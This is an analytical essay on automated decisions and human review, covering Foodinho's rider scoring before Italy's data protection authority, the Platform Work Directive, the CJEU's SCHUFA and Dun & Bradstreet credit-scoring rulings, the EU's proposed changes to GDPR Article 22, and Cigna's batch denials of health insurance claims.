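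By 2023 Foodinho was using a different formula to score riders, with four elements weighted differently in each city. In Florence, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), orders delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work in high-demand slots for 17% and missed bookings for 5%. The high-demand slots totalled six hours a week, usually at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday. Riders booked their slots on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and those with higher scores had priority.

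Foodinho argued that riders could book whatever slots they liked, but the Garante found from the company's own figures that some slots in Rome and Milan were fully booked every day. Foodinho had also defended the penalty for missed bookings by saying that no-shows harmed other riders who could have had the slot, which is true only if slots are scarce. The Garante concluded that the score significantly affected riders' chances of work and that no human was involved in assigning it, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

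### How a bad rating spreads

Suppose a few customers in Florence give a rider bad ratings, out of spite or because a restaurant forgot their drinks. Foodinho rescaled each element against all the riders in the city, so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 5:

rescaled value = 5 × (rider's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In an example the company gave, the values in a city ranged from 4 to 5. If a rider's average fell from 4.8 to 4.6, the rescaled value would fall from 4.0 to 3.0. With a weight of 33%, this would lower the rider's total score by 0.33, compared with 0.07 without rescaling.

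The rider now books later than before and misses the weekend dinners. If the high-demand element falls from 4 to 2 as a result, and the element for orders delivered falls from 3.5 to 3, the overall score drops by another 0.34 and 0.23. The total loss is then about 0.9, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from work the rider could not get. These figures are invented, apart from the weights and the scale, and the effect would be weaker in a city where slots rarely fill up. But a false rating can lower the score more through the other elements than through its own.

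A false rating can also last longer for riders who have little work. The score covered a rider's last 28 days of using the platform, which did not have to be consecutive, and gave recent days more weight. A false rating would therefore count for less than five weeks if the rider worked six days a week, but for 14 weeks if the rider could get only two days of work a week.

Riders had little chance of correcting such a rating. The app showed them their thumbs-up and thumbs-down but not which customer or order each one came from. They could send the support team a general objection, but they could hardly explain what had happened without knowing the order. Foodinho did not tell the Garante how it handled these objections or how they ended. Hiding customers' names is reasonable, since a rider may know where they live, but Foodinho could have shown the order to its own reviewer and told the rider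 the reason for the complaint.

### Foodinho's evidence of human review

The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a rider, in a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while he was making a delivery for Foodinho. An employee disabled Galassi's account so that nobody else could use it. The menu of reasons for closing an account did not include death, and the system automatically sent a standard deactivation message without anyone checking it first.

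By then Foodinho had 36,545 active riders, counting everyone who had delivered at least one order since January 2022. Like Uber, it said it made no fully automated decisions, and it submitted an expert report as proof. The experts had found 198 manual changes in the scoring and booking system across Italy in seven days. Garante Privacy considered this far too few for thousands of riders, and noted that changing some scores afterwards is different from having a person assign them.

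The experts also argued that employees could have handled all the account deactivations because there were so few. They counted 3,768 between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The inspectors found 6,369 for the whole year, about 17 a day, and 53,861 temporary blocks, about 148 a day.

The search itself had a worse flaw, because the experts selected only deactivations that carried an employee's email address and so could not have found any that the software carried out alone. They should have started with all the deactivations and counted those without an employee's address.

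In principle, Foodinho's procedure was better than the one Uber's drivers described. Foodinho suspended the account, emailed the rider about the suspected misuse and allowed six days for a reply. Staff then considered the reply and either reopened or closed the account. But the company could not show that staff had any real choice in some cases, such as when the software detected that someone had booked two slots in under a second. Temporary blocks, for reasons such as an expired document or too much cash in hand, were automatic, and employees got involved only when a rider sent the missing papers.

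Foodinho's system listed "bad rating" and "many reassignments" among the possible reasons for closing an account. The company said it used neither in Italy, but its data showed that employees had disconnected riders for reassigning orders, which means declining them or handing them back. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding riders or reducing their work for refusing orders.

In both decisions the Garante accepted that Foodinho could rely on the contract exception, so the company did not need an employee to approve every score. But it breached Article 22(3) because it had not given riders the safeguards that the exception requires.

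Foodinho also had no impact assessment in 2019, and a preliminary risk document had only "N/A" under measures to reduce risk. The company argued that its Spanish parent, which owned the software, was responsible for the assessment. The Garante disagreed because Foodinho was the controller of the Italian riders' data. In February 2024 the company produced an assessment of the score, but the assessment still did not address the specific risks of automated decisions.

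Deliveroo had some of the same problems, and the Garante fined it on 22 July 2021 (Garante Privacy, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, 2021). The law firm Hunton reports that the case concerned about 8,000 riders and that Deliveroo had not been transparent about the algorithm that managed their shifts. *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, lists breaches of Article 22(3) and of the duty to carry out an impact assessment, among others.

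### The checks that the Garante ordered

In 2021 the Garante gave Foodinho 60 days to provide human intervention and a way to contest decisions. The company also had 60 days to start verifying the accuracy of its results, and another 90 to finish. The same deadlines applied to preventing what Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* calls "discriminatory applications of feedback-based reputational mechanisms". According to the legal news service JD Supra, Deliveroo also had to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct.

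The 2024 decision repeated these orders. It also required Foodinho to look for excessive, outdated or inaccurate data, and to train its reviewers and let them disregard the software's output so that they would not come to rely on it automatically.

| Check | Fault it could detect | Fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic verification of results | A rating credited to the wrong rider | Unfair criteria that the software applies correctly |
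| Search for bad data | A document still marked as expired after the rider renewed it | A false complaint, stored exactly as the customer made it |
| Measures against misuse of ratings | A customer who marks down one rider after another | A single spiteful rating |
| Human intervention and a right to contest | An error that the rider notices and can describe | Errors that nobody contests |
| Trained reviewers who may disregard the output | A suspected fraud with an innocent explanation | Low scores that no reviewer ever sees |

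Foodinho's systems had faults that the first two checks would have found. Every Italian rider had a second rating, fixed at 4.5, which was left over from an old version of the app. When inspectors found this number in July 2023, the company did not know what it meant. The face recognition software, which checked that riders were not lending out their accounts, had a bug that closed the app during a scan. The system recorded this as a failed attempt, which could lead to an unjustified block. Testing would reveal the bug, but not that the scans were unlawful even when they worked. The Garante banned them because no Italian law authorised them.

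The same limitation applies to the score. In November 2023 a court in Palermo held that three of its elements were discriminatory: orders delivered, high-demand hours and missed bookings. The software might calculate all three correctly for every rider and still disadvantage someone whose disability limits their working hours. To detect this, Foodinho would have to compare the shifts that different groups of riders get, as lenders compare approval rates.

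The order on ratings requires Foodinho to repeat its check only when it changes how the algorithm uses feedback. But customers can become more prejudiced, or learn that a complaint gets them a refund, while the algorithm stays the same, so a check at fixed intervals would be better. The order for periodic verification also sets no interval, and it does not specify how many cases to test or what error rate is acceptable.

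The first round of orders probably did not achieve much. In 2024 the Garante found that Foodinho had made no significant change to its handling of riders' data since 2021, and treated this as an aggravating factor. In December 2023 the company was still contesting the earlier decision in court. The second fine was about €137 per rider, compared with €139 for the first, though the two counts of riders are not quite comparable. Foodinho could also settle by paying half the amount within the time limit for an appeal.

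### What the Platform Work Directive requires

EU governments adopted Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, on 14 October 2024. None voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to Philipp Dunkel's post *Zero for 27* (2026) on the blog Thoughts of European. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves that they are self-employed. Its rules on automated decisions also protect people who really are self-employed. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

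The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that, according to the European Commission's summary of these rules, workers have the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Articles 10 and 11 of the directive, which set out the details, cover decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*, so a platform cannot avoid these rules by arguing, as Uber and Foodinho did under the GDPR, that an employee was involved.

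Article 10 requires platforms to oversee their systems and, at least every two years, to evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including whether they receive equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part and receive the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a recurrence, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Monitoring outcomes in this way could detect criteria like those in the Palermo case, but two years is a long interval because a company may change its formula several times in that period.

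The platform must also employ enough people for this work, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The GDPR gives such protection to data protection officers but not to ordinary reviewers. Reviewers need this protection because overrides can cost the company money. A reviewer who reopens 40 accounts in a week may be letting some fraudsters back in, and a manager who sees only the fraud losses may want to replace the reviewer with someone stricter.

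The protection has limits. A platform could keep a reviewer in the job but allow only two minutes per case, which leaves little time to find a reason for an override. It could also dismiss a reviewer for overriding decisions and claim the reason was slow work. To prove otherwise, the reviewer would need records of overrides, workloads and later complaints, which the platform holds. The protection may also be weaker when a platform outsources work. Foodinho used two external call centres to register and support riders, and a platform that dislikes a contractor's decisions might not renew the contract.

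Article 10 also requires a human to take any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates an account or does equivalent harm. A human must therefore review the case before the decision is made, and Article 10 has none of the GDPR's exceptions. On a plain reading, it covers Foodinho's temporary blocks. Spending ten minutes on each of the 53,861 blocks in 2022 would have taken almost 9,000 hours, roughly the annual working time of five employees. A company with 36,545 riders can afford that, but the system would work only if reviewers could reach a case quickly when a rider really is committing fraud.

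A lower place in the booking queue is harder to classify. Missing one shift is a small loss, but a rider who misses every weekend dinner shift for a month may lose about as much as from a short suspension. If the harm is not equivalent to that of a suspension, software can keep ranking riders, and a human has to review a ranking only when a rider asks.

Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and to a contact person they can discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker then asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay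 compensation.

A rider with a false rating would benefit most from the explanation, because an honest explanation would have to mention the complaint. The two-week limit for an answer is less helpful, because Foodinho opened its calendar twice a week and a rider could miss four rounds of booking while waiting.

### Who met the deadline

Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, EUobserver). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. The fourth was probably Lithuania, which is listed with those three in the keywords of a Hungarian report on the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Hungary was late, and so was Poland, according to Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe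 kary* (2026). About half of the 24 states that Simet and Bacciarelli found without a law were debating one, and France was still drafting its bill.

In countries that are late in writing the directive into national law, its protection for reviewers does not yet bind private companies, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on them. Riders there still have their rights under the GDPR. The Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", and countries that do not may face fines.

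According to Stawiska, trade unions warn that some of the countries that are late in implementing the directive plan to weaken their existing labour laws when they do so. Platforms stress the flexibility of app work, but Simet and Bacciarelli say this flexibility often hides low pay, a lack of sick pay and the risk of losing one's income overnight.

In its defence before the Garante, Foodinho also raised a practical objection to the demand for individual treatment. The company, which had signed up 120,857 couriers in Italy since 2016, said that some standardisation of its automatic messages was inevitable. This is a fair argument for a reminder about an expired document but a weak one for a message that ends someone's work, since Foodinho closed only about 17 accounts a day.

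In Germany, where many food delivery riders work for subcontractors, the dispute is partly about who the employer is. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, called on the government to present a bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support the idea in *Employees without Employers*. Direct employment would also help with human review, because a subcontractor who receives a rider's complaint may be unable to see, let alone change, the order, the rating or the reason for a block in the platform's system.

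## Credit scoring at SCHUFA and Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

Uber and Foodinho calculated their own scores and acted on them. In consumer credit, a credit agency usually estimates how likely a person is to repay, and a separate business, such as a bank, shop or phone company, uses the estimate to accept or refuse the person. If an applicant complains, the agency may say that it only supplied a number, and the bank may say that the number came from the agency.

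In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In February 2025, in a case about the Austrian subsidiary of the business data company Dun & Bradstreet, it set out what explanation people can demand of such decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22.

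### One company scores, another refuses

SCHUFA holds data on most adults in Germany. It uses statistics about people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to meet their payment obligations, and sells the resulting score to lenders and other businesses.

Case C-634/21 began when a lender refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but refused, citing trade secrecy, to say which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action against SCHUFA. OQ then sued the authority in Wiesbaden, and the court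 there referred the case to the CJEU.

SCHUFA was right that it had not refused the loan. But a person in OQ's position needs several things, and neither company can provide all of them:

| What the applicant needs | Credit agency | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of a wrong debt | Can correct its file and recalculate the score | Can disregard the debt, but not correct the agency's file |
| Reasons for the low score | Knows the data and their weights | Usually knows only the score |
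| Reasons for the refusal | May not know the lender's cut-off or other criteria | Knows both |
| A new decision on the loan | Cannot make one | Can make one |

A reviewer at either company therefore sees only part of the case. An underwriter at the bank may have full authority to approve the loan but no way to see that the low score comes from someone else's unpaid phone bill.

### Why the score counted as a decision

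SCHUFA's scoring was clearly profiling carried out by software. It was harder to determine whether a score that one company passes to another is a "decision" under Article 22.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges read the word broadly because Article 22 covers acts that affect people in many ways, not only acts with legal consequences. Under Recital 71, a decision also "may include a measure". They concluded that calculating a probability could qualify as a decision.

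To assess the effect on the applicant, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that the bank then "draws strongly" on the score, and that the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

The CJEU also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA's calculation would be a preparatory step outside Article 22, so SCHUFA would not need an exception or have to offer safeguards. OQ could not use Article 15(1)(h), the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, to get that information from SCHUFA, which knew the logic. The bank might have to provide the information but generally would not have it. The court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it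 to get around Article 22. The gap would be wider if an employee at the bank reviewed each refusal, since then neither company would be making an automated decision.

The CJEU also confirmed the Article 29 Working Party's view that Article 22 is a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. SCHUFA must therefore meet one of the three exceptions before it calculates a score that a client will draw on strongly.

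It is not obvious which exception to the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions would cover SCHUFA's scoring. SCHUFA has no loan contract with the applicant. The contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which might allow an agency to rely on the bank's contract, but the CJEU did not rule on that. Few applicants would freely and explicitly consent to scoring that could lead a bank to refuse them. The remaining exception is for decisions authorised by legislation. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act sets conditions for the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, adding that a national law cannot authorise scoring that disregards the GDPR's basic principles and legal grounds.

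### Overrides in 1% and 30% of cases

Suppose an agency gives low scores to 1,000 people who apply to a bank, and the bank's staff approve 10 of them despite the score and refuse the other 990. This fits the Wiesbaden court's phrase "almost all cases", so the agency's score is very probably a decision.

Now suppose the staff override a low score in 30% of cases, approving 300 applicants and refusing 700. A lawyer for the applicants could point out that the bank refuses only 5% of people with good scores, so people with low scores are 14 times as likely to be refused. The bank could answer that people with low scores also tend to have lower incomes and more debts, and that its staff would have refused many of them without any score.

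To find out, the bank could draw 200 of the low-score files at random, remove the score and have other employees decide them. If they refuse 60%, the score changed the result for only about 100 of the 1,000 applicants, because 600 of the 700 refusals would have happened anyway. If they refuse 15%, the score accounts for about 550 refusals. The override rate is 30% in both cases, but the bank relies on the score far more in the second.

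The CJEU set no percentage or test. "Almost all cases" described the facts before it and was not a minimum, so a bank with a 30% override rate cannot be sure whether the ruling applies to it. The outcome for a bank with a 1% override rate is not entirely certain either. Its staff might read every file thoroughly, verify the applicant's income and debts, and still agree with the score 99 times out of 100. The bank's own decision would then have meaningful human involvement, and it is open to argument whether the bank still "draws strongly" on a score that its staff have confirmed from other evidence.

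Another problem for the agency is that its legal duties depend on what its clients do. It may sell the same score to a bank that follows it in 99% of cases and to a phone company that follows it in 70%. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its clients considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. Those clients have an interest in saying so, and a company can draw strongly on a score even if it also uses other information. An agency that wants to rely on such assurances should require clients to report regularly how many people with low scores they accept. It would be simpler to treat every score sold for credit decisions as falling under Article 22.

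Both companies also need records that can be matched. Besides its log of reviews, the bank should record the score it received and its cut-off. The agency should keep the data and model version behind each score long enough to answer a complaint. Without those records, the bank can prove that an employee looked at the score, but not that anyone checked whether it was right. If both files carry the same reference number, a reviewer at the bank can ask the agency about that calculation, and a regulator can trace a refusal from the first data entry to the final letter.

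### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain

The second case, C-203/22, started with a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused to enter into or extend it because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer, CK, not creditworthy enough.

CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, citing trade secrets. In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h), because it had neither given CK enough information nor adequately explained why it could not. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so in 2020, although the company had supplied nothing further. CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court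 referred the case to the CJEU.

According to the Vienna court, the information CK received suggested that CK's creditworthiness was good, even though the operator had refused CK a contract for €10 a month. CK could not tell whether the information failed to describe the calculation the company had really used or something had gone wrong between the calculation and the refusal.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so a general account of how credit scoring works is not enough. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The court linked this right to the safeguards in Article 22(3), because people cannot usefully express their view or contest a decision without knowing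 the reasons for it.

Sending the customer a complex mathematical formula does not meet this standard. Neither does a detailed description of every step, because it is not concise or intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

### How an explanation reveals a wrong debt

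Suppose an agency estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2 − 1.5D − 0.2E + 0.05Y

*D* is 1 if the file contains an unpaid debt and 0 if not, *E* is the number of credit enquiries in the past year, and *Y* is the number of years at the current address. The lender refuses everyone whose probability is below 80%.

An applicant with three enquiries and four years at the same address is refused. The agency's file also contains an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. So z = 2 − 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability is about 52%.

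If the agency sends only the formula, most applicants will not understand it. Even a statistician could not find the mistake, because the formula does not show that the agency set *D* to 1. An applicant who understood the formula would assume that *D* was 0, calculate a probability of 83% and wonder why the lender had refused.

A useful explanation would list the data and work out the alternatives:

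| Change to the file | Estimated probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | Refused |
| No credit enquiries | 67% | Refused |
| No unpaid debt | 83% | Accepted |

The applicant now sees that the refusal depended on a debt on file. They can reply that they never owed it, and a reviewer can compare the name, date of birth and address on the debt with those on the application. The same table would help an underwriter who reviews refusals before they go out, since it shows which entry is worth checking.

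The agency could produce this table only if it knew the lender's cut-off of 80%. Without the cut-off, it could state the probabilities but not the results. The lender has the cut-off but lacks the alternative probabilities. The two companies could solve this in their contract, for example by having the agency send each score with the three entries that lowered it most.

Counterfactual explanations can also mislead. A company could truthfully tell this applicant that 20 more years at the same address would have brought the probability to about 75%, which is still too low, and never mention the debt. In a complex model, many different changes to the inputs could affect the result, and the company chooses which to report. The explanation should therefore include the entries with the greatest effect and the values the company used.

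An accurate explanation also does not show whether the formula is fair. If people from one district move house more often because their rents are rising, the formula will lower their scores. Each of them will receive a correct explanation, and only outcome monitoring would reveal the pattern.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued, as Uber and Ola did in Amsterdam, that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that the right to an explanation has to be balanced against such secrets, but ruled that the company could not decide the balance alone.

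A company that considers some of the information protected must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. In the example above, it might order the agency to disclose the debt, the enquiries and their effect on the result, but let the agency keep the exact coefficients secret. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome of that balancing in advance.

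This procedure lets an outsider test a company's claim to secrecy, but it can be slow. CK won in court in 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still explaining what that judgment entitled CK to receive. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. A company can avoid most such disputes by preparing one description of its model for the regulator and another for customers before it starts using the model.

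### Enforcement and reform in Germany

At the end of September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers who had good credit records. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them adequate information. The commissioner took the company's cooperation into account when setting the fine.

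These cases were easier to explain because the company that refused the cards also had to answer the customers. A lender that uses a purchased score can also expect customers to ask why they were refused. If the lender automated the refusal, "The agency gave you a low score" is a poor answer, because the customer still does not know the cut-off or what other factors counted.

In February 2024, Germany's government responded to the SCHUFA ruling with a bill to replace Section 31. The new provision would have given scoring a clearer basis in national law, so that it could rely on the second exception in Article 22. In return, the bill would have barred agencies from using special category data, people's names, their addresses or data from their use of social networks, and required them to tell people which criteria had influenced their score most. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended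 early in 2025, and any later version must also meet the CJEU's conditions.

Banning the use of addresses in credit scoring would stop an agency from marking people down for living in a poor district. People in those districts might still get lower scores, since other data, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card, may also differ between districts. Outcomes would still need to be monitored across districts, which would be harder if the agency had deleted people's addresses.

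In 2025 SCHUFA presented a simpler score of 100 to 999 points, based on 12 criteria, that consumers can check by adding up the points. The criteria include the age of the oldest credit card and the time at the current address. A points table is much easier to explain than a model with hundreds of variables, and someone who lost points for a late payment can ask which payment it was. The table may predict repayment slightly less well, but lenders and applicants can see how it works.

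Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, loan applicants can also ask the lender for human intervention if the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing. They can request an explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The condition omits the word "solely", so a bank cannot reject the request by showing that an employee approved the loan refusal. An applicant like OQ would no longer have to prove how strongly the bank had relied on the score before getting a review. If the mistake is in the agency's file, however, the bank's reviewer needs the agency's help to find it.

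### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. It is separate from the omnibus on the AI Act, which legislators handled faster. The Commission wanted to change Article 22 in two ways.

One proposed change would restructure the article, replacing people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a company may make such decisions only on one of the three existing grounds: contract, law or explicit consent. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected in a position paper that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Logically, "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" exclude the same decisions, but the change could still matter in court because judges usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

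The other change, to the meaning of "necessary", would affect companies more. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This is nearly the opposite of the Article 29 Working Party's test, which depends on whether the company has a less intrusive alternative.

Today a regulator can ask the hypothetical lender with 3,000 refusals a month why it does not hire people to read them. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could reply that it must decide about each applicant before offering a contract, so a decision is always necessary, and whether a person could make it would no longer matter legally. Almost any automated refusal of credit would then count as necessary. EDRi concluded that the change would significantly expand companies' discretion.

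The Commission also has a reasonable argument. Given enough time, a human could make almost any loan decision, so the contract exception would cover very little under a strict test. The legislators who wrote it presumably meant companies to be able to use it. The Commission's proposal also keeps the right to human intervention for anyone who contests the result.

But review on request left 147 of the hypothetical lender's 150 wrong refusals in place. The present test gives a lender some reason to look at such files before refusing anyone, because otherwise the lender may be unable to justify automation. If legislators remove that reason, they should replace it, for example with a duty to sample refusals and correct the errors found. The Commission's change to Article 22 contains no such duty.

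### What the member states changed

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, worked on the proposal for most of 2026. EDRi welcomed an early draft that appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council's later compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), shows that this was only part of the Council's changes to the proposal.

In that text, the member states restored the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" and kept the existing safeguards and the stricter rule for special category data.

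Yet the member states kept the Commission's reading of "necessary" in the explanatory recital. Under the recital, a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. A company with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. A lender would therefore compare models with each other, not with a human underwriter. This change would save lenders more work than the one the member states reversed, though the reversed one mattered more in principle.

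Under the current article, the test is whether the *decision* is necessary for the contract, while under the May compromise text it is whether "such processing" is necessary. A court could read this to mean that the automation itself must be necessary, which is closer to the Working Party's view. But the recital supports the opposite reading, and judges use recitals when an article is unclear.

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (document 14756/26). It probably treats Article 22 much as the May text did, because the later changes on record concern other subjects. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of 22 June, lists last-minute changes on pseudonymised data, biometric data and transfers to foreign tax authorities. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie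 re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the autumn revisions strengthened trade secret protection and added a Commission report on the burden for small companies.

| Text or body | Basic rule | Can automation be "necessary" if a human could decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Working Party read it | Prohibition with exceptions | Not if the human alternative is effective and less intrusive |
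| Commission, November 2025 | Permission on three grounds | Yes |
| Council compromise, May 2026 | Right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions | Yes, according to the recital |
| European Parliament | No position yet | No position yet |

The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the whole package in February 2026. White reports that their criticism of a narrower definition of personal data supported the member states' decision to keep the existing one. The authorities' established position on automated decisions is in the Working Party's guidelines. If legislators adopt the Commission's reading of "necessary", the European Data Protection Board will have to rewrite the part of the guidelines on that term.

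### Where the negotiations stand

The Council and Parliament can start negotiating only after Parliament has adopted its position. That should happen in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). In March 2026, EU leaders asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year, so this one will miss the deadline.

Parliament is divided over the package, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates each amendment by its effect on privacy. Rijo reports that the privacy organisation noyb judged that 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group would weaken privacy. These totals cover the whole package, so they are a poor guide to how Parliament will vote on Article 22.

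Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand. For Article 22, such an assessment could estimate how many people lenders refuse automatically, how many ask for a review and how often the review changes the result. This would help legislators judge how much protection people would lose if fewer companies had staff read the files before a decision.

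Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May compromise changes the meaning of "decision", so a score could still count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. An agency would also still have to explain the score. The easier contract exception would help the lender that signs the contract, but it would remain unclear whether an agency with no contract of its own could use the exception.

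## Health insurance denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

A lender can refuse a loan based on a purchased score without anyone at the lender or the company that sold the score looking at the case. In many American states, however, one of a health insurer's doctors must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A qualified person with the authority to decide otherwise therefore signs the denial, but the disputes at Cigna and UnitedHealth raise the question of whether that signature shows that anyone reviewed the case.

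The patients have no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR to rely on. They are suing under insurance, employee benefits and contract law, where much depends on what the insurer promised and what the patient can prove. Neither case has reached trial.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, one of Cigna's medical directors, signed the denial letter. ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated the case with The Capitol Forum in 2023, found from internal records that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

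Cigna called the process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. Software compared incoming claims with the list and sent the mismatches to a medical director, who rejected them in batches with an electronic signature. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

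In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Reviewing the same claims at ten minutes each would have taken 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 145 doctors for the two months. Dopke alone denied 121,000 of them, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

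Former executives said Cigna wanted to avoid real reviews because having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. Cigna had therefore paid such claims without reading them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing each file properly would have cost more than that, so the denials would save money only if nobody read the files.

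Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients have the medical knowledge to pursue a dispute over $350 for that long.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds proves

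Time per case is easy to record, since a system that records signatures can also record when the reviewer opened each file. Short times can show that reviews did not happen. Suppose a doctor needs at least two minutes to open a file and compare it with the insurer's policy. In 100 hours, Cigna's doctors could have done this for at most 3,000 claims, or 1% of the total, even if they had spent no time on the rest. A long time is weaker evidence that a review did happen, because a file can stay open while the doctor answers emails.

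The average also doesn't show how the doctors divided their time. If they had spent five minutes on each of 1,000 claims and clicked through the other 299,000 at the former doctor's speed of 0.2 seconds each, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. A regulator should ask how long the doctors spent on each claim and why some claims got more attention than others.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings" by automatically approving those with the correct diagnosis codes. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews came after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. In court, the company described ProPublica's article as "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California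 Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna may be right that PxDx sped up payment of claims that matched its list, but that does not explain how its doctors handled the claims that did not match. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that the company had paid all these claims before PxDx and then stopped.

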